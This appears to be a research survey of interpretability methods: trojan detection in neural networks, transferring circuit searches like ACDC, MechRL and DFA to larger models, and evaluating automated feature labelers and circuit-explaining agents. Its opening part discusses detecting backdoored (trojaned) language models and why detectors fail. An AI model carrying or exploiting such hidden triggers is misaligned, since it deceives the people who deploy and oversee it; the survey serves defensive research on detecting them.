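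A low cross-entropy can be misleading too. In one malware round, a team achieved the lowest cross-entropy by restricting its detector to two outputs, 0 and 0.92. A version without this restriction had a higher cross-entropy but separated clean from trojaned models better, with an AUC of 0.99 instead of 0.96.

Retraining a detector for new models adds uncertainty because someone has to choose the settings. Reese and colleagues retrained an ICSI detector with 128 different learning rates, which control how much the classifier changes at each training step, and ran each version on 119 object-detection models. About 10% of the 15,232 verdicts were wrong, and the errors were spread across the range of learning rates, so no part of it was clearly safe. With its recommended settings, this detector had an AUC of 0.99. For a new kind of model, finding settings to recommend would require labelled examples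 to check them on.

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, and many came from clean models that made a lot of mistakes. The organisers responded by requiring high accuracy from the models they released, which made the test fairer but less realistic. Clean models can also learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans, and they blur the line between the "clean" and "trojaned" labels that detectors learn from.

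### Large language models

Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting trojans in large language models remains an unsolved problem. Weight analysis becomes less accurate in large, complex networks because the traces a trojan leaves in the weights become statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach as models grew, but it requires much more computation, and there are too many possible text inputs to make searching for a trigger feasible in the largest models.

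Four detectors earned perfect scores in the April 2024 round, but the official test set had only 12 models. A detector that judges 80% of models correctly would get all 12 right about 7% of the time. This is a reason to give the scores less weight, in addition to the failures on less reliable triggers described earlier.

General-purpose models might avoid the shortage of labels, since they don't need a training set of trojaned networks. But when GPT-6 Astra identified the poisoned language model in the experiment described earlier, it had a clean model to compare it with. Someone checking a single suspect model may not have a clean one.

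## Can a search for circuits be learned on one model and used on a larger one?

Researchers haven't yet shown convincingly that a circuit search learned on one model can be used on a larger one. MechRL, Khadka's learned search, works on behaviours that were not in its training, but only in GPT-2 small. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, DFA, that predicts circuits in a larger model from a smaller one. But fitting DFA requires running the larger model many thousands of times, and for some pairs of models its predictions are barely better than chance.

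### How ordinary searches work

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), introduced by Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, starts with every connection in place and works backwards from the model's output. At each component it overwrites one incoming connection with its value from a corrupted prompt. It removes the connection for good if

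$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of it so far, $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the connection, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher chooses. $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. For the task of continuing a range of years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But the results depend heavily on the set-up. On two transformers compiled with Tracr, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it overwrote values with zeros, and did poorly when it used values from corrupted inputs.

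ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for every connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If a connection carries the value $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the original prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, the effect of swapping them on a score $L$ is roughly

$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

or the change in the value times the sensitivity of the score to it. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide this number for every connection. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) timed both methods on 200 examples of the John and Mary task. ACDC took over five hours and attribution patching took 21 seconds, though its circuit was much less faithful.

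The estimates are rough. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared them with true patching effects in a small model and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). Ranking connections by these estimates still matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A later variant, EAP-IG, makes the estimates more accurate by computing the gradient at several points between the two prompts. MechRL depends on EAP-IG, and DFA uses a version that scores whole components.

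Both methods test one connection at a time, so a component with a backup can look unimportant. In GPT-2 small's John and Mary circuit, backup heads take over when the main name-copying heads fail. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found in *Slaying the Hydra* that ordinary patching gave an effect of 0.74 for the backup heads and 0.14 for the main heads. When they also held later components at their normal values, so that nothing could compensate, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

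### A search policy trained on twelve behaviours

MechRL first ranks GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections with EAP-IG and keeps the top 3,000. Its policy then prunes these candidates. The policy's input includes each connection's score and rank, the layers and types of the components it joins, which connections are already gone, and running figures such as the current faithfulness. At each step the policy can stop, cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, or cut every remaining connection out of one component, but it can't undo a cut. After each cut, one patched run of GPT-2 measures the new faithfulness.

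The reward for a step is the change in

$$\Phi = \left(1 - \frac{k}{3000}\right) - 5\,\max(0,\ f_{\text{target}} - f)$$

where $k$ is the number of connections left, $f$ is their faithfulness and $f_{\text{target}}$ is the faithfulness of the full candidate set. Cutting 30 connections therefore earns 0.01, but the policy loses more than it gains if the cut pushes faithfulness more than 0.002 further below the target.

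Khadka trained the policy on four rewordings of each of three tasks: the John and Mary completion, year ranges and Python documentation. The frozen policy then searched for circuits for seven new behaviours, with sixteen attempts at each, and Khadka kept the most faithful result. Khadka also tried briefly training the policy further on each new behaviour.

| New behaviour | Known components found, frozen policy | Connections, frozen policy | Connections (faithfulness) after further training | Connections (faithfulness), ACDC |
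|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 7 of 7 | 628 | 390 (0.99) | 67 (0.94) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 11 of 12 | 480 | 440 (0.94) | 163 (0.91) |
| Acronyms | 7 of 8 | 491 | 445 (0.96) | 103 (0.94) |
| Simple syllogism | 5 of 5 | 1,175 | 290 (0.92) | 108 (0.93) |
| Opposite syllogism | 9 of 9 | 779 | 700 (0.94) | 155 (0.92) |
| Capital of a country | no published circuit | 753 | 650 (0.89) | 113 (0.72) |
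| Multiple choice | 3 of 3 | 819 | 700 (0.93) | 217 (0.94) |

The frozen policy's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.997 for pronouns but only 0.83 to 0.87 for the syllogisms, capitals and multiple choice.

There is good evidence that the policy learned something general about pruning. Khadka trained new policies from scratch on the seven behaviours for more than twice as long as the original policy's further training, but their circuits were still 1.3 to 3.3 times larger. The original policy also doesn't just copy the ranking it starts from. On nine of the ten behaviours compared (these seven and the three training tasks), its circuit was at least as faithful as one made of the same number of top-ranked connections.

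The recovery of known components is weaker evidence than it looks. Even the smallest of the frozen policy's circuits has 480 connections. Each connection joins two components, so GPT-2 small's 158 components (the heads, the MLPs, the input and the output) have an average of about six connections each. A circuit of this size could include most of the known heads by chance.

ACDC found smaller circuits than the policy did on nine of the ten behaviours, often several times smaller. On the tenth, naming capitals, ACDC never reached the required faithfulness of 0.9, and the policy's circuit fell just below it.

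The policy doesn't clearly save computation either. It needs about 2,500 runs of GPT-2 per behaviour, compared with 3,400 to 19,900 for ACDC, but training it took about 600,000. It saves roughly 5,800 runs per search on average, so it would have to search for about a hundred circuits to make up for its training. With further training it would never make up the difference, because that takes about 40,000 runs per behaviour, more than ACDC needs. Khadka accepts that the policy does worse on both size and computation, and presents it as evidence that a search procedure can be learned and reused.

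### Why a larger model is harder to search

All of these results come from GPT-2 small, so they show transfer across behaviours but not across model sizes. The policy scores every connection separately with the same weights, so its design could accept a graph of any size, including one from another model.

The obstacle is the number of connections. Each component in a transformer can feed every later one, so $n$ components form about $n^2/2$ pairs. CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, has about ten times as many components as GPT-2 small and about 120 times as many connections (3,872,820). A candidate set of 3,000 connections would contain 9% of those in GPT-2 small but less than 0.1% of those in CodeLlama-13B.

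For some behaviours, searching only the 3,000 top-ranked connections might be enough. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* describes a search that learns a separate mask over the connections for each task. In CodeLlama, it found a circuit of 1,041 connections for evaluating Boolean expressions, which got 79% of answers right, compared with 82% for the full model. But MechRL could find such a circuit only if the initial ranking put nearly all of its connections in the top 3,000 out of almost four million.

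The ranking already fails this test for induction in GPT-2 small. Khadka had to leave induction out because a faithful circuit needed around 16,000 candidates. This omission is unfortunate because induction heads are among the mechanisms with the best evidence of recurring across model sizes.

Khadka suggests training another network to predict how each cut would change faithfulness, so that the policy could search the whole graph without running the target model each time. That network would also be learned, so its predictions could be wrong on a new model too.

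### Projecting scores from a small model onto a larger one

DFA starts with an importance score for every attention head and MLP in the smaller model, computed by attribution. Llama-3 1B has 528 of these components and Llama-3 3B has 700, so DFA learns a matrix $W$ with 528 rows and 700 columns. Multiplying the smaller model's scores $s_S$ by $W$ gives a score for each component of the larger model, and a sigmoid function turns these into a soft mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1:

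$$m = \sigma(s_S W)$$

The mask then blends two versions of each component's activation in the larger model, one from the original prompt and one from the corrupted run:

$$\tilde{A}_j = m_j A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m_j) A_j^{\text{corrupt}}$$

Training adjusts $W$ to minimise

$$D_{KL}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{masked}}) + \lambda\,\overline{m}$$

The first term is small when the masked model makes the same predictions as the intact one. The second term penalises the average mask value $\overline{m}$, because without this penalty the best solution would be to keep everything.

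This procedure requires running the larger model on every training example, but it doesn't require a known circuit in that model. The smaller model's scores provide an initial guess about which components matter, and patching the larger model determines how to translate that guess. Once $W$ is fitted, a new task requires only the smaller model's scores and one multiplication, but a different pair of models requires a new $W$.

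### How good are the transferred circuits?

Shao and colleagues scored the circuits with the circuit performance ratio from *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025). Here faithfulness $f$ is the share of the full model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one that survives when only the circuit is intact. The benchmark measures it for circuits $C_k$ that keep a fraction $k$ of the model, at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100%, and takes the area under the resulting curve:

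$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk$$

A useless ranking scores about 0.25 rather than 0 because faithfulness has to reach 1 when the circuit includes the whole model. The last two measured sizes are 50% and 100% of the model. Even if faithfulness is 0 at every size up to 50%, the area under a straight line between the last two points is $\tfrac12 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.25$.

Scores can also exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can outperform the full model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues criticise the ratio for rewarding such circuits. They also object that it weights the step from 1% to 2% of the model and the step from 50% to 51% equally, even though almost any ranking has recovered the behaviour by then.

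The best results were for Llama-3 1B to 3B, where a random ranking scores 0.25 on every task:

| Task | Attribution run directly on 3B | DFA trained on the other five tasks | DFA trained on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Multiple choice about colours | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Easy science questions | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
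| Hard science questions | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| **Average** | **0.38** | **0.44** | **0.38** |

Shao and colleagues also trained $W$ on the task most similar to the one being tested, such as subtraction when testing addition. Only the four arithmetic and science tasks have such a close match. On those four, this averaged 0.45, about the same as the 0.46 from training on all the other tasks.

Shao and colleagues call the circuit found by direct attribution the "gold" circuit, but DFA scores higher on average. Its whole advantage comes from the John and Mary task and arithmetic, where the gold circuit is barely better than random. On the three multiple-choice tasks, DFA averages 0.44 and direct attribution averages 0.49. So scoring above the gold circuit mainly shows that it is a poor reference.

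Other results also suggest that scoring whole components is a weak baseline. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) compared methods on Llama-3.1 8B. Ranking individual connections scored higher than ranking whole components on four of five tasks, all but the multiple-choice task about colours. On the hard science questions, the scores were 0.98 and 0.26. Mueller and colleagues point out that including a component means counting all its outgoing connections, so these circuits can't be as small.

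The test on unseen tasks, which Shao and colleagues call zero-shot, is also easier than the name suggests. The training tasks included subtraction when they tested addition, and each set of science questions when they tested the other. The colour questions have the same four-choice format as the science ones. Of the six tasks, only the John and Mary task doesn't closely resemble another, and DFA scored 0.31 on it.

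DFA uses information from the smaller model. Shuffling that model's scores lowered the average from 0.44 to 0.30, and shuffling the columns of the trained $W$ lowered it to 0.27. A fixed matrix that matched layers by relative depth scored 0.25.

But the controls don't show whether this information is specific to the task. Some components may be useful for almost any task in both models, and $W$ could score well by mapping one such group onto the other. This is plausible because Li and Subramani's circuits of whole components overlapped heavily between tasks. Shuffling would break that mapping too, so it can't rule out this explanation. A better control would give the trained $W$ the smaller model's scores for a different task. If the predicted circuit did equally well, the mapping would not be specific to the task.

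A more flexible mapping made transfer to unseen tasks worse. Shao and colleagues replaced $W$ with a small neural network, which raised the average from 0.38 to 0.50 when they trained the network on the test task but lowered the average from 0.44 to 0.32 on unseen tasks. They also tried fitting $W$ to the larger model's attribution scores instead of its behaviour under patching. This averaged only 0.31 on unseen tasks, even though it used labels that DFA does not use.

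### Larger gaps and other families

| Smaller and larger model | Direct attribution on the larger model | DFA on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2, small to medium | 0.45 | 0.21 |
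| GPT-2, small to large | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the gap in size grows, but the Llama results don't clearly support this. Starting from the 1B model, DFA scored about the same on the 8B model as on the 3B model, while direct attribution worked much better on the 8B model than on the 3B model. For the 8B model, starting from 1B also worked better than starting from 3B, despite the larger gap.

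The Qwen results are close to random at every gap. Shao and colleagues summarise results as a percentage of the direct attribution score, which makes them look better than they are. On the colour questions, for example, DFA's best result for the smallest Qwen pair was 28% of the direct score, but a random ranking would score 23%.

GPT-2 may be the most worrying case, because DFA failed to transfer the circuit that researchers have studied most, even between neighbouring sizes of the same family. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 small got 92% on their version of the John and Mary task, but at most 10% on the other tasks, so it has little to transfer on those. On the John and Mary task, direct attribution scored 1.42 in GPT-2 medium, while DFA scored 0.25, the same as a random ranking. Training $W$ on the task itself gave only 0.22.

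All of these pairs are within one family. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* found different circuits in different architectures at about 1 billion parameters. It argues that if this persists above 70 billion, researchers will have to search each frontier model separately, and suggests looking instead for regularities shared by a class of models.

DFA also saves only a modest amount of compute, because the direct attribution it replaces needs little. The standard setting for direct attribution takes five gradient steps per example, while most versions of $W$ that Shao and colleagues tested on unseen tasks were trained on more than 45,000 examples. DFA would be most useful if it found better circuits than direct attribution, but on the 8B model it found worse ones.

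### Other learned searches

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a network to find where a model stores a concept, a narrower task than finding a circuit. The network receives a description such as "the country of a city" and the target model's activations on two prompts. It then chooses which token positions and which directions in activation space to swap between the prompts. If it has found the right place, swapping the activations for Paris into "Vienna is in" makes the model answer "France". On Llama3-8B it scored 84.7 on a standard benchmark, compared with 76.0 for an earlier method that used hand-chosen positions. But Sun and colleagues trained and tested it on the same model, so their results provide no evidence about transfer between model sizes.

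Sun and colleagues' work shows how a learned search can get the right result for the wrong reason. Their search network could have learned to check whether the prompt asked about the target concept and to intervene only when it did, without finding the concept. They prevented this by hiding part of the prompt from the network. They also had to adjust a penalty on blending activations from many positions. When the penalty was absent or too strong, the network still scored about 94% with blended swaps but failed when it had to match positions one to one.

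There is little evidence about learned searches on models above 8 billion parameters. In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) describe a graph network that predicts which groups of features belong to a circuit. Its labels come from experts or from exhaustive search on small models. Exhaustive search is feasible only for tiny models because $n$ components have $2^n$ subsets. They report results on models up to Llama-70B and a transfer coefficient of 0.82 from Llama-7B to Llama-70B.

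That would be the most direct evidence of transfer across size, but it deserves little weight. The coefficient measures how similar the circuits' structures are, not whether a circuit from one model explains the other. The circuits also leave out attention heads. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is partly circular because it uses the same kind of ablation as the search. They also report the lowest coefficient as 0.38 in one place and 52% in another.

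Searches that start from scratch on each task are becoming easier to run on large models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran their method, JuntaLearner, on models up to Llama-3.1-8B. It learns which sets of attention heads matter by patching many heads at once, and the compute it needs doesn't grow with the number of candidates. If searches like this remain practical on larger models, there will be less reason to transfer a circuit from a small one.

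## Do automated labelers describe larger models' features correctly?

Automated labelers can write useful labels for features in models with up to about 70 billion parameters, and some trained labelers now write better labels than the ones they were trained on. But labelers that read a feature's vector need retraining for each target model, usually on labels written by another language model. The tests for checking whether labels are correct are also flawed, so scores on large models are hard to interpret.

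### The explain-simulate-score loop

Most current labelers build on a method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. An explainer, GPT-4, reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description. A simulator, also GPT-4, then reads only the description and some test passages, and predicts the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $\hat a_t$ and the real activations $a_t$ over all tokens $t$ in the test passages:

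$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

A label can get a perfect score even when half of what it describes doesn't activate the neuron. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The test uses the five passages that activate the neuron most and five random ones. Suppose each passage has 64 tokens, and "2000" appears once in each of the top five. The simulator uses the label to predict high activation on both "2000" and "2001", so the label scores 1 unless a passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of finding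 one among the five random passages is about 0.5%. Even then, five correct predictions of high activation and one false one among 640 tokens give a score of 0.91.

Labels can score well and still misdescribe when a neuron activates. Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose labels had all scored at least 0.8. On average, 64% of the words that fitted a label activated its neuron, and 50% of the text that activated the neuron fitted the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero.

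The score also doesn't measure how a neuron affects the model's output. OpenAI's summary of the work gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter or help count sentences, and the label "full stops" would fit either way.

Bills and colleagues also tried scoring by effect on output. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, this method replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's predictions move:

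$$1 - \frac{\text{change in predictions when using simulated activations}}{\text{change in predictions when using the neuron's average activation}}$$

The score is 1 if the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 if they work no better than a constant. It ignores errors that don't affect the output, but it took too much compute for routine use. It also can't distinguish the two full-stop neurons if the simulator predicts both perfectly.

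Huang and colleagues tested the neurons' effect on output more directly. They took prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced one neuron's activation with its value from another prompt, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the labelled neurons conveyed the concepts in their labels to the output. The labels might be wrong, but a concept might also be spread over many neurons, so that changing one has little effect.

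### Scores on larger models

In 2023, label scores fell sharply as the model being explained grew. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. Even in GPT-2 XL, only about 0.6% of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short label can describe. Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that were easy to explain, and these averaged 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. A low score can therefore reflect a poor choice of what to label rather than a poor labeler.

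The next year, labels for a larger model's neurons scored much higher. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about five cents each. Their method generates many candidate labels per neuron and keeps the one with the highest simulation score. For one neuron in the last layer, the candidates ranged from "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, to a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86.

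Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the winning labels, then used its labels for 8,000 neurons to fine-tune an explainer with 8 billion parameters. The smaller model scored slightly higher than the one it learned from. On 100 random neurons, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could revise each label after seeing its score. Scores declined until layer 11 and then rose, so later layers aren't always harder to label.

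The test changed along with the model, so these results don't show that larger models are easier to label. Choi and colleagues had fine-tuned their simulator to predict activations from labels. With an ordinary prompted simulator, the same labels averaged 0.38 and the human's labels averaged 0.34. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between labels and activations that a person wouldn't recognise, and so give high scores to labels that people can't interpret.

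### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

Features from sparse autoencoders usually represent fewer unrelated concepts than neurons do, and researchers have labelled very large numbers of them. Simulating a feature's activation on every token is slow at that scale, so researchers often use faster tests. In detection, a language model reads a label and judges which passages should activate the feature. In fuzzing, the language model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the label.

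A scorer can pass some of these tests without reading the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small stored on Neuronpedia, a public library of features and their labels. Passages that didn't activate the feature had 3.6 marked tokens on average, while those that did had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number of marks in non-activating passages, was right 97% of the time, compared with 84% for language models that read the labels. On 500 new features, a similar rule that wasn't given this number was right 90% of the time.

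The scorers may not have used this shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the tests without it, the accuracy of the one original scorer that could be rerun barely changed. Chen also found no proof that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. But a high score isn't evidence for a label if a rule that doesn't use the label scores just as well. Chen cites two other studies in which autoencoders scored almost as well as ordinary ones when they were applied to untrained transformers or had random feature directions.

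A difference in scores between GPT-2 small and the larger Gemma-2-2B might also come from the length of the test passages. Neuronpedia's stored tests use 17-token passages for GPT-2 small and 127-token passages for Gemma-2-2B, and in a separate experiment, Chen found that passage length alone changed simulation scores.

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that labelers can work on much larger models. Its labeler inserts a feature's vector into the input of the target model, which then writes the label itself. Training adjusts only a small adapter, not the target model. In its simplest form, the adapter multiplies the feature's vector by one number and adds a fixed vector to it.

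Pepper and colleagues compared an adapter's feature labels with the labels it had learned from. They had a model write text to fit each label, then checked whether the text activated the feature. In a 70-billion-parameter model, it did so 70% of the time for the adapter's labels and 50% of the time for the original labels. Part of this advantage may come from variety, because they chose the best of six candidates for each feature. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the adapter's labels reached 59%, compared with 51% for the original labels and 56% for the original labels plus five paraphrases. On another set of features, the adapter's labels only tied with the original labels at detection.

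About 85% of the improvement in the adapter's loss (its error at predicting the labels) came from the added vector, which is the same for every feature. So most of the improvement came from learning what labels look like in general rather than from reading individual features.

### Training models to explain themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can explain it. In the main experiment, they used labels from Neuronpedia to fine-tune several explainer models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B from the features' vectors. The explainers then described features held out of training, as well as whole activations, which they had not been trained to describe.

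| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | Agreement with the original labels, new features | Simulation score, new features | Simulation score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | same model | 76.2 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.94 | 77.0 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.89 | 77.1 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted conversion | 0.54 | 74.1 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
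| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial conversion | – | 63.9 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 70.3 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Copying the most similar feature's label | – | 58.5 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

A language model rated agreement from 0 to 100. The target's descriptions of itself had a slightly higher simulation score than the labels it had trained on, which scored 0.43.

The target explained its own activations much better than the 70-billion-parameter model did. But the earlier Llama-3-8B did about as well as the target, which suggests that the advantage comes from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. Li and colleagues found that explainers with more similar activations generally did better, although they compared only a few models. Similarity doesn't explain every result, however. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version agreed with the labels more than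 the target itself did (57 compared with 43), and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.

In the other two tasks, the explainer predicts the result of an experiment on the target. In activation patching, the target completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", with some of its activations replaced by those from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer predicts whether the answer changes and to what. In the other task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint. The labels for both tasks are measured results, so they are ground truth about what each intervention does.

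| Target and task | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Explained by itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, patching | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, patching | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, removing a hint | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

The figures are the share of predictions that were entirely right. Each model again explained itself best, but the patching results don't show that it did so by reading activations. When Li and colleagues trained explainers without the inserted activation, Qwen still got 59.9% right about itself and Llama 45.2%. Each predicted itself better without the activation than the other model predicted it with the activation. Much of the advantage may therefore come from a model's ability to predict its own answers from the text.

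### Moving a labeler to a larger target

Li and colleagues trained every explainer on labels from the target it would explain. They did not test a labeler trained on one model and used on another without retraining, or a small explainer on a larger target. But if similar activations matter, a labeler that reads a small model's vectors will probably do badly on a larger model with different activations.

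Converting between the two models' activations can help. Li and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter explainer a linear map from the target's activations to its own. When they fitted this map to pairs of activations beforehand, instead of starting from random numbers, the explainer's agreement on new features rose from 64 to 74, close to the target's 76. On whole activations, however, its simulation score rose only from 0.13 to 0.34, well below the target's 0.50. A labeler transferred this way could score well on features like those in its training set and still be unreliable on anything else.

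Training the larger model to explain itself avoids the conversion and may need fewer labels. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, less than 1% of the full training set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71–89% of its final performance at explaining its own features, depending on the measure. Qwen3-8B, trained to explain Llama's features, reached 24–66% of its final performance. But self-explanation still requires labels for thousands of the larger model's features, and in practice another automated labeler produces them.

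Labelers that take passages as input, like Transluce's, don't need the two models' activations to be similar, so they can be applied to a larger model immediately. They can still fail if the larger model's features respond to patterns unlike those in their training examples. Choi and colleagues trained and tested Transluce's labeler on neurons from one model, so their results don't show whether this happens.

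### How errors in the labels pass into the labeler

A labeler trained on proxy labels can correct some of their mistakes. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B activates on phrases such as "rather than", but its original label describes technical terms about computation. Li and colleagues' explainer correctly described the feature as marking comparisons and contrasts, and scored 0 for agreement with the original label. Li and colleagues checked 100 descriptions with this score by hand and found that the original label was at fault in about 44% of cases and the explainer in about 27%. The rest were errors by the judge or features that activate too rarely to describe. Because these cases were the worst disagreements, these percentages don't show how many labels are wrong overall.

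A labeler trained on existing labels can correct random mistakes in them, because most similar features have better labels. But if the same kind of feature always gets the same wrong label, training rewards the labeler for repeating the mistake. For example, Neuronpedia describes neuron 2771 in the first layer of GPT-2 small by saying that nothing activates "Neuron 4", and its label for neuron 1950 also mentions "neuron 4". The number probably comes from the prompt that produced the labels.

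Other systematic errors are harder to notice. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes a neuron that was labelled as responding to words about financial markets when one prompt was used, and to the word "to" when others were used. The paper rated the first label 1.4 and the best of the others 4.8. A labeler trained on thousands of labels from the first prompt could learn to describe topics rather than grammar. Most labels are also based on passages that activate a feature strongly, so they tend to miss what causes weaker activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites evidence that labels made this way are unreliable and easy to manipulate.

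Holding back some features for testing doesn't reveal these errors, because their labels come from the same source. To see how much this can hide, suppose that every feature has one right label, a share $q$ of the proxy labels are right, and the labeler agrees with a share $a$ of them. Its true accuracy can be anywhere from

$$\max(0,\ a+q-1) \quad\text{to}\quad 1-|a-q|$$

The lower limit applies if the labeler's disagreements all fall on correct labels, and the upper limit if they correct as many wrong labels as possible. For a labeler that agrees with 90% of the held-back labels:

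| Share of proxy labels that are right | Possible accuracy of the labeler |
|---|---|
| 95% | 85–95% |
| 80% | 70–90% |
| 60% | 50–70% |

If the proxy labels are less accurate for a larger model, the labeler's accuracy can fall even if it agrees with them as often as before. For example, a labeler that agreed with every proxy label would be exactly as accurate as the labels.

Comparing labels with the target model's activations is a better check, but it isn't always independent. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their simulator on Neuronpedia labels too, so the simulator may have learned some of the same errors.

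Researchers can also test labelers on functions built to respond to a known concept. Atkinson and Feucht describe one such test, in which a labeler called SASC recovered 88% of the concepts, or about 67% under harder conditions. They note that the text it searched came from the same dataset as the concepts, which may have inflated the results. Another limitation is that the functions respond to concepts people have already named, and a large model's features may not match any named concept.

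### Agents that explain circuits

AI agents can run experiments on the target instead of learning from proxy labels. Khan and colleagues gave agents the circuits from 84 InterpBench networks, each trained to keep a known mechanism. For each component, the agent recorded its activity, proposed a role and wrote code to test the proposal by intervening on the component. If the test refuted the proposal, the agent could make another, up to three in all. It then chose one of five role tags and described the component in words. In the network that counts "x"s, for example, the first MLP is an "indicator" because it marks each "x", and the attention head is an "aggregator".

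Khan and colleagues also tried three of the models on a circuit from Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, that adds three numbers.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench: right role tag | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| InterpBench: quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| InterpBench: right description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
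| InterpBench: code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B: components described correctly | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | not tested |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because a labeler that always answered "mapper", the most common tag, would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions were considerably weaker than the tags.

In a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models' proposals almost always fitted their observations. Most failures came in testing. Some plans checked only part of a claim. For example, one agent proposed that an MLP detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens, but its planned test didn't check whether the MLP combined anything. Often the code failed because of programming mistakes. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only about half of its code ran.

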